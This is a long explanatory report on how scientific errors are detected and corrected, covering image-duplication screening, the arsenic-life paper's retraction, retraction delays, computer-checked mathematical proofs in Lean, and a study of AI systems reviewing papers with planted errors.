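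Careful screening of images before publication seems to reduce duplication. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which does this, had duplicated images in only 0.3% of its papers, compared with 12.4% at the worst journal in the sample. Part of the difference may be due to authors with doubtful images avoiding the stricter journal.

People can compare the pictures within one paper, but not with everything published before. A paper with 20 images has 190 pairs to compare, while checking them against a library of a million images requires 20 million comparisons. Software typically picks out distinctive points in each image, such as the corner of a band, and describes the pattern around each one in numbers that change little when someone rotates, resizes or brightens the picture. It then looks for groups of points in one image that a single shift or rotation would line up with matching points in another.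 One matching point could be a coincidence, but dozens that line up almost certainly come from the same picture.

When software finds matching images, a person still has to decide whether the match is a problem. For example, researchers may legitimately show the same control image in several figures from one experiment, and the software can't distinguish this from improper reuse without the description of the methods.

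Publishers now use such programs routinely. In 2025 the American Society for Microbiology announced in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that it had adopted one called Imagetwin. The society says that screening before publication saves much of the staff time that later corrections and retractions would take.

The society also warns that paper mills use AI-generated figures. In principle, duplicate detection cannot catch these, because a newly generated picture of a blot has no earlier copy to match. Detecting them requires a different kind of program that looks for statistical traces left by the image generator, and those traces can change with every new generator.

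### Tortured phrases

Text can also contain signs of copying. Some paper mills run published articles through software that replaces words with synonyms, so that plagiarism checkers don't recognise them. The software also replaces technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness" and "breast cancer" becomes "bosom peril". In 2021 Cyril Labbé, who had earlier found the SCIgen papers, and two colleagues named these "tortured phrases" and began searching the literature for them.

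Anyone can search for tortured phrases with a list of known examples and a search engine. One odd phrase may only be a poor translation, but an article with a dozen of them is unlikely to have had an attentive author, reviewer or editor. The method finds only clumsy paraphrasing. A language model can reword an article and keep the correct terms, so newer paraphrased papers may contain no tortured phrases.

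### Forgers who know the checks

None of these checks can establish that a patient existed. A careful forger could generate 100 imaginary patients by computer with realistic ages and weights, divide them at random, add a treatment effect and calculate every result from the spreadsheet. The means would pass GRIM, the p-values would pass statcheck and the groups would differ at baseline by about as much as random allocation would produce. Ioannidis thinks that Carlisle caught only "the uneducated sloppiness" in the spreadsheets at *Anaesthesia* and missed more skilful manipulation.

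Forgers can also run the free programs on their own manuscripts, or learn from a rejection. In 2012 researchers in South Korea submitted a trial on the timing of breathing tubes to the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia*, which rejected it after Carlisle found that the patients' data did not match the summary. According to Scientific American, the researchers then sent the paper to *Anaesthesia* with different patient data. Carlisle recognised it and *Anaesthesia* rejected it, but a third journal published it a few months later and retracted it only in 2017. Of the 62 trials that Bramley and colleagues classed as concerning, authors had resubmitted 36, to *Anaesthesia* or elsewhere, and 11 of these showed suspicious changes.

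A trial with false data is often published elsewhere after one journal rejects it. Carlisle found that 24 of the trials with false data had later been published, 21 of them outside *Anaesthesia*.

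## How long errors last: the arsenic-life paper and the record of retractions

After publishing a flawed paper, a journal can correct it, attach an expression of concern (a notice that the editors have doubts) or retract it, which tells readers to stop relying on it. Scientists often say that science corrects itself, because other researchers test important claims and discard the false ones. This can happen long before the journal warns other readers. In 2010 *Science* published a paper about a bacterium that supposedly used arsenic in place of phosphorus. Most specialists rejected the claim within months, but the journal didn't retract the paper until almost 15 years later.

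### What the reviewers wrote

Every known organism needs phosphorus, which forms part of the backbone of DNA. Felisa Wolfe-Simon, a NASA astrobiology fellow, and 11 colleagues took a bacterium called GFAJ-1 from Mono Lake, an arsenic-rich lake in California. They grew it with no added phosphate and plenty of arsenate, a toxic chemical relative of phosphate. Without the arsenate, it did not grow. They also found arsenic in samples of its DNA, where they estimated that it had replaced about 4% of the phosphorus. NASA announced the discovery at a press conference on 2 December 2010, the day the paper appeared online.

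*USA Today* obtained the three reviewers' reports on the arsenic-life paper through a freedom of information request and published them in 2013. Sandwalk's *Reviewing the "Arseniclife" Paper* (2013) quotes from all three, which are enthusiastic. One reviewer called the methods "straightforward" and raised only minor points. Another found the paper "a rare pleasure" to review and "just about publishable as is".

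According to hatewasabi's *Arsenic life reviews leaked*, the remaining reviewer did recommend the crucial test, which was to isolate the DNA and RNA and measure how much of the phosphorus arsenic had replaced. The authors responded with a new figure showing arsenic in DNA extracted from a gel. *Science* published the paper even though the figure did not settle the question, since arsenic merely sticking to the DNA could have given the same result.

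The reviewers may have had the wrong expertise. The science journalist Carl Zimmer wrote that he had contacted a dozen of the best experts he could think of, and none had reviewed the paper. In a comment under Why Evolution Is True's *Science finally retracts the 2010 “arsenic life” paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon* (2025), Rosemary Redfield, a microbiologist at the University of British Columbia, wrote that she suspected the reviewers knew the specialised measuring techniques but not basic microbiology.

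Unlike Schön's reviewers, these reviewers had an important clue. The authors reported that their "phosphate-free" medium was contaminated with a small amount of phosphate. Sanders (2025), in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, notes that the figures were in a supplementary table. A microbiologist could have asked whether that was enough phosphate for the bacteria to live on.

### From blog posts to failed replications

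Redfield criticized the arsenic-life paper on her blog within days. According to Columbia Journalism Review, she argued that contaminating phosphate could explain the bacteria's growth and that the researchers had not purified the DNA well enough to remove loose arsenic. Zimmer collected other experts' reactions in *Of arsenic and aliens*. Shelley Copley of the University of Colorado told him the paper should not have been published.

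*Science* delayed the print version for six months. It appeared in June 2011 with eight critical "technical comments", a reply from the authors and a note from the editor. Redfield and four colleagues then obtained the bacterium from the original team and tested the claim directly. Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012), in *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, describe three results:

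| Test | What the arsenic claim predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with very little phosphate | Arsenate helps | Similar growth with and without arsenate |
| Stability of the DNA | Links containing arsenate break quickly in water | Long strands still intact after two months |
| Washing and chemical analysis | Arsenic stays in the DNA | Water removed most of it, and none was detectably bound |

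The second test is especially informative. If arsenic had replaced 4% of the phosphorus, about one link in 25 would have contained it, and the DNA should have broken into pieces about 25 units long. The pieces were actually more than 30,000 units long. The chemical analysis could have detected arsenic in as little as 0.1% of the links.

The replication differed from the original experiment because the bacteria in Redfield's laboratory would not grow in the original medium until the researchers added a nutrient, such as the amino acid glutamate. They could not explain why the first team's bacteria had needed arsenate, but suggested that the first team's arsenate contained an impurity that served the same purpose as the glutamate.

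*Science* published the study in July 2012 with one from ETH Zurich that also concluded that GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic but depends on phosphorus. Most experts had by then long considered the matter settled, according to Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*.

### Retraction without misconduct

The paper stayed in the literature for another 13 years. According to the retraction notice, in 2012 *Science* retracted papers only for data manipulation or for problems that authors reported, and its editors saw no sign of fraud. They still see none, but the journal now also retracts papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions.

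*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025, although nobody had found new evidence against it. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) traces the decision to a 2024 inquiry from a *New York Times* reporter who was writing about Wolfe-Simon. Negotiations with the authors over the wording began in January 2025, with mediation from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals.

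All 11 surviving authors objected, and ten signed a letter of protest. They stood by their data and argued that disputes over interpretation are a normal part of science. They also accused *Science* of going beyond COPE's guidelines, since the journal alleged neither misconduct nor error in its notice. One of them, the geochemist Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that the failed replications had departed from the original conditions in important ways, and that the authors had answered the contamination argument in 2011.

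The authors are right that the notice is vague. The editors named contamination as the problem only in a separate blog post. Anbar says the authors first saw that post when a reporter sent it to them. Thorp, the editor-in-chief, replied that a notice would not usually contain that much detail. But a reader who finds the notice years from now will need that detail to understand what was wrong.

The authors' argument from the retraction guidelines is weaker. COPE allows retraction when there is clear evidence that a major error, even an honest one, has made a paper's findings unreliable. The added glutamate leaves some room to dispute the growth experiment, but it does not explain how DNA full of unstable links could survive for two months. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why the authors had not used the intervening years to do the obvious experiments that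 would answer their critics.

Some people who thought the paper was wrong still opposed retracting it. The chemist Steven Benner, who had voiced doubts at NASA's press conference, told Scientific American that the paper had "met the fate of many papers that were wrong" and should stay. The biologist Jerry Coyne would reserve retraction for fraud and misconduct and add a disclaimer to papers like this one. NASA also asked *Science* to reconsider the retraction. Patricia Foster, a research ethicist at Indiana University, supported retraction because researchers were still citing the paper and she wanted anyone who opened it to see a warning.

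The disagreement is largely about whether a retraction is a label or a punishment. A reader would learn nearly the same thing from Coyne's disclaimer as from Foster's warning. But because people associate retraction with fraud, honest authors have a strong reason to resist it, and editors have a reason to put it off. *Science* has retracted ten papers for unintended errors since 2019, a spokesperson told Scientific American, so its policy has changed in practice. However, Thorp has no plans to review every other paper that drew technical comments, so an old error may stay in place until someone asks about it.

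### Where the time goes

Before a journal retracts a paper, someone has to notice the problem and report it, and the journal has to respond. If misconduct is possible, the authors' institution usually investigates too. The authors may contest the decision at any point. Two other famous papers took about as long to be retracted as the arsenic paper, but for different reasons.

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Other researchers refuted it fairly quickly, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew its main conclusion. *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until 2010, when it did so on ethical grounds, days after Britain's General Medical Council had ruled against Wakefield. Sanders blames the delay mainly on Wakefield's refusal to accept the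 evidence.

In 2006 Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a particular protein cluster caused memory loss in rats, a finding that supported a leading theory of Alzheimer's disease. An investigation by *Science* made doubts about the paper's images widely known in 2022. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024 after the senior author, Karen Ashe, accepted that some images had been manipulated. Lesné did not agree to the retraction.

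| Paper | Published | Problem widely known | Retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefield, *The Lancet* | 1998 | By 2004 | 2010 |
| Lesné, *Nature* | 2006 | 2022 | 2024 |
| Wolfe-Simon, *Science* | 2010 | 2010 | 2025 |

Lesné's paper went 16 years before its problems became widely known, and the formal process took another two years. Critics found problems in the arsenic paper within days, and nearly all the delay came afterwards. The *Lancet* paper based on Surgisphere's data had neither delay, because outsiders spotted the problems at once and the co-authors retracted it themselves.

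Most cases attract far less attention, and even a clear complaint can go unresolved for a long time. In December 2025 the agricultural researcher Lisa Lobry de Bruyn told two Elsevier journals that a new article on soil conservation in China closely resembled her own paper on forests in Bangladesh. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher was still investigating almost a year later.

PubPeer, a website where anyone can comment on published papers, reported in November 2026 that 20,784 papers had received comments there before journals retracted them, about 35% of the 59,843 papers retracted since the site opened in 2012. The median time from first comment to retraction was ten months. This median leaves out papers that drew valid criticism but that no journal has retracted, so it makes journals look faster than they are.

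The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a report on these delays in November 2026. According to a Chinese news article about the report, *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文乐乐, 2026), nobody has good data on how long journals take to act, because they rarely disclose when they learned of a problem. The report recommends that editors finish most reviews of a single paper within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months, whereas COPE asks only for a "timely" response.

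The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* also calls for editors to judge a paper's reliability separately from any misconduct investigation. This could save a lot of time, because an institution has to establish who did what and whether they meant to, while a reader mainly needs to know whether the result can be trusted. Editors would still need the data, though, and sometimes only the institution can get them.

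The Academies postponed the publication of their report by five days to correct authors' first names in some references (*Statement on Publication of New Report*, 2026). A publisher can fix errors quickly when it finds them before publication and nobody contests them.

### How many papers journals retract, and how fast

The Retraction Watch Database, the main public record of retractions, had more than 60,000 entries in July 2025 (Retraction Watch, *Weekend reads*, 2025) and more than 68,000 in November 2026, according to a later edition. It grew by roughly 6,000 entries a year. Journals publish something like three million articles a year, so they retract about one in every 500. Bik and colleagues found duplicated images in about one biomedical paper in 26. Some of those duplicates were harmless, but the gap suggests that journals never retract most papers with serious problems.

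Retractions usually come about 2.4 years after publication, according to the Retraction Watch data that 文乐乐 cites. בליזובסקי (2026), in *האקדמיות בארה"ב*, an Israeli article on the same report, puts the delay at about three years. An older analysis of 2,047 biomedical retractions by Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2013) found an average of 33 months. Delays were longer for fraud than for error, which makes sense because honest authors often report their own mistakes.

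Two retractions from 2026 illustrate the difference. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* retracted a trial of Long COVID treatments the same year it was published, because its authors had left out the dose of one drug. The journal published a corrected version the same day. *Science Translational Medicine* retracted a 2022 vaccine paper more than four years after publishing it, following an institutional investigation. A former doctoral student had fabricated data in the paper.

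Mass retractions complicate these averages. Hindawi, a publisher Wiley bought in 2021, accounted for about 80% of the just over 10,000 papers that journals worldwide retracted in 2023, by *Nature*'s count. Many of its retracted articles came from special issues run by guest editors. Most were only a year or two old, so including them lowers the typical delay but reveals little about how long a journal takes to resolve a dispute over one paper. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, also warns that large batches of paper-mill retractions can skew the data.

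Such batches are still common. Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026) reports that the Taylor & Francis journal retracted the papers in October 2026 amid suspicions of paper-mill activity. Web of Science had dropped the journal in May 2025. IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers for tortured phrases that same autumn.

A high number of retractions can therefore mean that a publisher looks for problems. A researcher named Oppenlaender compared publishers and found that Elsevier retracted the least, in work covered by Retraction Watch. He attributed such differences partly to editorial culture and detection methods, and only partly to the amount of misconduct.

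### Citations after a retraction or a failed replication

A retraction helps only if researchers notice it. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Some authors had probably finished writing before the retraction notice appeared, and others may have cited an uncontroversial detail. Even so, readers of those articles would rarely have learned that the source was unreliable.

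Retracted papers also appear in work that people use to make decisions. Retraction Watch reported that in 2026 a new system for flagging retracted papers found scores of them in Cochrane reviews, which doctors rely on for summaries of medical evidence. It reported separately that just over 400 US patents cite retracted papers.

Journals usually attach no notice to papers that fail to replicate. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) compared citations of papers tested in three large replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year on average than those that replicated. The gap did not shrink after the failures became known, and only 12% of later citations to these papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to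 results they find interesting.

The headline result is fragile. The economics project covered only 18 studies, and the *Nature* and *Science* project, where the gap was largest, covered only 21. A few papers with thousands of citations can change the average of such small groups. The papers also differed in topic, so the comparison can't show that unreliability, or the surprise that may come with it, leads to more citations.

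Better evidence suggests that a failed replication does little to reduce a paper's influence. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 of the articles in the Open Science Collaboration's psychology project. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, a difference that chance could explain. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing an original study also cited its replication.

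### What specialists believe and what the literature records

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of how widely researchers accept a claim. The arsenic paper had 326 citations by the time it was retracted, but these included the eight technical comments, the authors' reply and other work disputing the claim. Someone outside the field who saw only the number might take it as a sign of an influential discovery.

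People often describe the arsenic case as a success for self-correction. In December 2010, the month the paper appeared, the climate-science blog RealClimate published a post about it called *Science is self-correcting*. The post's author welcomed the quick public criticism, but thought that formal, reviewed comments were still necessary because people would refer to them later.

The specialists also acted quickly in large part because the claim contradicted well-established chemistry and NASA had announced it to the world. Experts therefore had good reason to doubt it and to spend time testing it. Lesné's result fitted an existing theory, and its images escaped wide scrutiny for 16 years. A false result that is neither surprising nor famous may never attract anyone willing to repeat the study. Even when someone does repeat it, correction comes only after others have relied on the error.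 This is a serious limitation wherever mistakes are dangerous, as they may be in AI safety research.

People outside a field depend on the written record because they don't hear what specialists say to one another. A student who found the arsenic paper online in 2020 would have had to look up the comments and the two replications to learn that it was wrong. The National Academies recommend that journals publish interim notices while they investigate, link every notice to its article and make the information readable by software. Reference managers and journals could then warn authors about a retracted source before they cite it.

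## Mathematical proofs: from referees to computer checking

A mathematical proof contains all the evidence for its theorem, so checking it requires no new data, whereas Redfield had to grow the bacteria again to test the arsenic-life claim. A reader with enough skill and patience can check a proof completely. But some proofs are so long that nobody has the patience, and mathematicians have relied on results that no single person had checked from beginning to end.

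### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. In that arrangement the spheres take up π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. The American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. Hales reduced the problem to about 5,000 possible configurations of spheres, then used a computer to rule out a counterexample in each, which meant solving roughly 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof consisted of about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

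The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to 12 referees led by the geometer Gábor Fejes Tóth. After about four years, he reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

Spot checks don't help much with such a proof, because a single wrong case can invalidate it. If one of 5,000 cases is wrong and the referees recheck 500 at random, they have only a 10% chance of finding it. Mathematicians also need more than the 99% certainty that would be excellent in most sciences, because they build long arguments on earlier theorems. If an argument uses 50 theorems, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

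In 2003 Hales started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite the whole proof, including the calculations, in a form that a computer could check step by step. He and about 20 collaborators finished in 2014. They found and corrected errors in the original version, but the computer check confirmed the theorem and resolved the referees' remaining doubts.

Authors may also be unsure of their own proofs. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Peter Scholze, a leading German mathematician, finished a proof so convoluted that he thought he might have missed something. He asked for a computer check, which confirmed his proof.

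### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every inference. Rewriting an ordinary proof in this form is called formalising it. Flyspeck used two older proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the most widely used one today is Lean, which its creator, Leonardo de Moura, released in 2013.

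A small part of the program, called the kernel, does the final check by applying a short list of logical rules. The person, search program or AI system that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the kernel accepts only steps that follow from the rules.

Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. Define a number as even if it equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The proof then goes as follows:

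1. The first number is 2 × k and the second is 2 × m, by the definition.
2. Their sum is 2 × k + 2 × m, which equals 2 × (k + m).
3. k + m is a whole number, so the sum is even, again by the definition.

If someone wrote 2 × (k × m) in the second step, the kernel would reject the proof. But a proof assistant can't check whether a definition matches what its user meant. If "even" were mistakenly defined as 3 × k, the same proof would work with 3 in place of 2, and the kernel would accept it. The result would be a correct theorem about multiples of three, wrongly labelled as a theorem about even numbers.

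Some mistakes in the statement of a theorem are discovered because the proof can't be completed. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if it is stated for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as well-formed, but nobody can prove it.

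Trying to prove a theorem will usually expose a statement that is accidentally false, but people still have to look for true statements that are weaker than intended or about something else, because the attempt won't expose those.

The check can also go wrong. A proof may assume the desired result as an extra axiom, so careful readers have Lean list every axiom the proof uses. The kernel may contain a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof, and Buzzard notes that Lean has had one. A second, independently written checker reduces this risk. These problems are much easier to guard against than an oversight somewhere in thousands of pages, because everyone who uses Lean relies on the same small kernel and has a reason to test it.

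### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations in which combining any two gives another in the collection and each can be undone. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, 16 infinite families "of Lie type" and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

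The hard part of classifying the finite simple groups is proving that the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Scientific American reported in 2015 that some people thought it was closer to 10,000 pages. No referee ever had the whole proof to assess. Its acceptance depended partly on trust and consensus, which Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats as part of the proof's history.

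That consensus formed too early. Daniel Gorenstein, who coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. But one large case, the "quasithin" groups, rested on an unfinished manuscript. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese article on the formalisation, notes that closing the gap took until 2004 and a further 1,221 pages. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith wrote those pages. For about two decades, anyone who cited the classification as a theorem was citing a result that nobody had fully proved. Specialists came to know about the gap, but mathematicians in other fields could easily have missed it.

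In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days, equivalent to more than 600 pages of the original proof a day. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books behind the work. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column that they were satisfied with Axiom's formalisations.

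The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions that an author forgot to state. Axiom counts 34 departures from the published record that were more noteworthy and that it had to resolve. Quanta Magazine instead counts 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 papers.

The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. John Walter's 1986 argument for it relied on a false claim that a certain class of groups was closed, meaning that particular operations never lead outside it. 虎嗅网 names the counterexample as PSL₂(49), which has only 58,800 elements, a tiny number by the standards of the subject. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026)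 that the theorem is true even though the published proof was wrong.

So the experts were right about the theorem but wrong twice about whether they had proved it. This is a good record for 15,000 pages, but it is little evidence about the reliability of ordinary papers. Hundreds of specialists had used the classification for decades, and a missing simple group would probably have caused contradictions elsewhere. A false lemma in a paper that nobody builds on would not be exposed this way.

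People still have to judge whether Axiom proved the right statement. Human experts carefully check Lean's main library, Mathlib, but it lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups. The statement therefore relies on an AI-generated library, in which about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter, according to Xena. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would finish in 56 hours, but Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

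Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If someone had defined the Monster incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. This argument works only for definitions that are too narrow. A definition that is too broad would add extra groups to the list, making it easier to prove that every simple group is on it. Only someone who reads the definitions can rule out that kind of error.

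### The Yang–Mills committee

The same question was harder to answer for a result in physics. Yang–Mills theories describe forces such as the one that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with them successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent quantum theory in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that such a theory exists. The proof does not establish a "mass gap", a minimum energy for the theory's particles, which the million-dollar prize for this problem also requires.

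OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" in its announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to examine them. For Yang–Mills, five physicists and mathematicians formed a committee under David Gross, a Nobel laureate. One of them, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem.

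The committee did not need to referee every inference. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the Lean version agreed with the ordinary written proof, which ran to 1,147 pages according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

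The committee found a problem that Lean could not have detected. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. To prove that a theory exists, mathematicians list the properties it must have and then construct something that has them all. If the list is too short, a different theory might also satisfy it, even though the proof is valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

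The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. A proof assistant cannot check this. A Lean file shows which formal results a proof uses, but someone who knows the literature has to judge who first thought of the method.

Mathematicians criticised the committee for withholding the proof during its review. Douglas and colleagues see good arguments on both sides. They think the weak theorem and the missing credit justify a short, fixed delay, so that the proof can appear with an account of what it establishes. But they concluded that a group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November they released all the remaining material they had from OpenAI, marked as unassessed.

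The case for early release is stronger for a computer-checked proof than for an ordinary manuscript, because any outsider with a suitable computer can confirm that the proof is valid. Outsiders could also have helped to compare the definitions and trace the earlier work. Until someone has done that, though, journalists and other readers may think "computer-checked" applies to the announcement as well as the formal theorem.

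### What became easier to judge

The cost of formalising a proof fell very quickly in 2026:

| Proof | Finished | Time taken | Mostly written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | 2014 | 11 years | People |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | September 2026 | 11 days | AI agents |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 24 days | AI agents |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, again | November 2026 | 30 hours | AI agents |

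Both proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem are by Anthropic's AI systems. Quanta Magazine reports that as recently as May 2026, a paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks turned out to be full of errors. By November, a formal check had confirmed a result whose proof had been in doubt for years. Harald Helfgott had claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but his argument had early problems and grew to more than 500 pages.

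Running such a check can require a powerful computer. Buzzard's own ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Computer checking still takes far less expert time than refereeing. The result also doesn't depend on a journal's reputation, and the Simons Foundation reports that mathematicians can confidently build on formalised work wherever it appeared.

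A theorem used to be harder to judge the longer its proof was. For a formalised theorem, the difficulty depends mainly on the length of the statement and its definitions. According to Anthropic, the only Lean that a person wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem was the one-line statement of the goal. Many mathematicians could check that line in a minute. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code before any proof begins.

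Readers also have to check that the code and the paper are about the same theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and Xena counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the headline result, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might assume it did. Three of the papers without Lean code have been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that formalisation would catch.

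Computer checking has not made it easier to judge a result's importance. A proof assistant will accept a trivial identity as readily as a solution to a famous problem, and it can't identify which of 722 papers deserves a mathematician's time. Judging importance and credit still takes experts, who are in short supply. The Yang–Mills committee has received several proofs from other researchers and cannot promise to review them all.

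## AI systems as reviewers

A proof assistant can only check what someone has written in its formal language. Most papers are in ordinary prose and make claims about data, methods and earlier research that logical rules can't settle. A language model can read such a paper much as a reviewer does and list its problems in minutes, usually for less than three dollars, but the list may be wrong or incomplete. Researchers therefore test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers, as the *BMJ* did with human reviewers.

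### 357 errors in 30 preprints

Íñigo Zubeldia, a cosmologist at the University of Cambridge, and colleagues describe one of the most careful of these tests in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They took 15 astrophysics preprints from one day in April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints from one day in July, all newer than the training data of the models they tested. Language models then made three altered copies of each paper, with one error of each of four types in every copy. Each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one:

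| Type | Example of a subtle error | Example of a blatant error |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Wrong sign on a minor term | An equation whose units can't match |
| Numbers | A second decimal that differs between abstract and text | Percentages that add up to more than 100 |
| Citations | A slightly misquoted value from another paper | The reverse of the cited paper's conclusion |
| General | "Affect" in place of "effect" | An abstract that contradicts the text |

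One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in total.

The team tested twelve systems. Six came from running three models on their own, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with two different prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was 978 lines on what to check and how. Two more systems were Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available AI reviewers. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with computer algebra, programs that recheck numbers and a module that reads the cited papers.

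Three other language models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, voted on whether each review had identified each planted error. When the result was uncertain, one of the three reassessed it using the full paper. Without seeing the votes, a member of the team checked 132 of these decisions, all for a single paper, and agreed with 127. In the other five, the panel had decided that the review identified the error and the team member disagreed, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

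To count false positives, the team looked at the problems the systems reported in unaltered copies of the papers. Language models sorted these into real, clearly false and ambiguous problems, and used programs to check the numerical and mathematical ones. This part of the test is less reliable because the models agreed much less often without a list of planted errors to consult, and nobody checked their verdicts by hand. The team also judged mathematical complaints with Skepthical's own mathematics module, which may have favoured Skepthical.

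### What the systems found

| | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Clearly false reports, astrophysics | Clearly false reports, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
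| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5's error detection rate was about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro's in both fields. Two small open models trained to review or check papers found less than 3% of the errors. The three leading models in the table were older than the best available in December 2026, so current systems probably do better.

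Skepthical's lead in astrophysics also depends on the prompt. With a third, 471-word prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors, which is not significantly different from Skepthical's 70.6%. However, 17.1% of GPT-5.5's reports on unaltered papers were clearly false, about six times Skepthical's rate.

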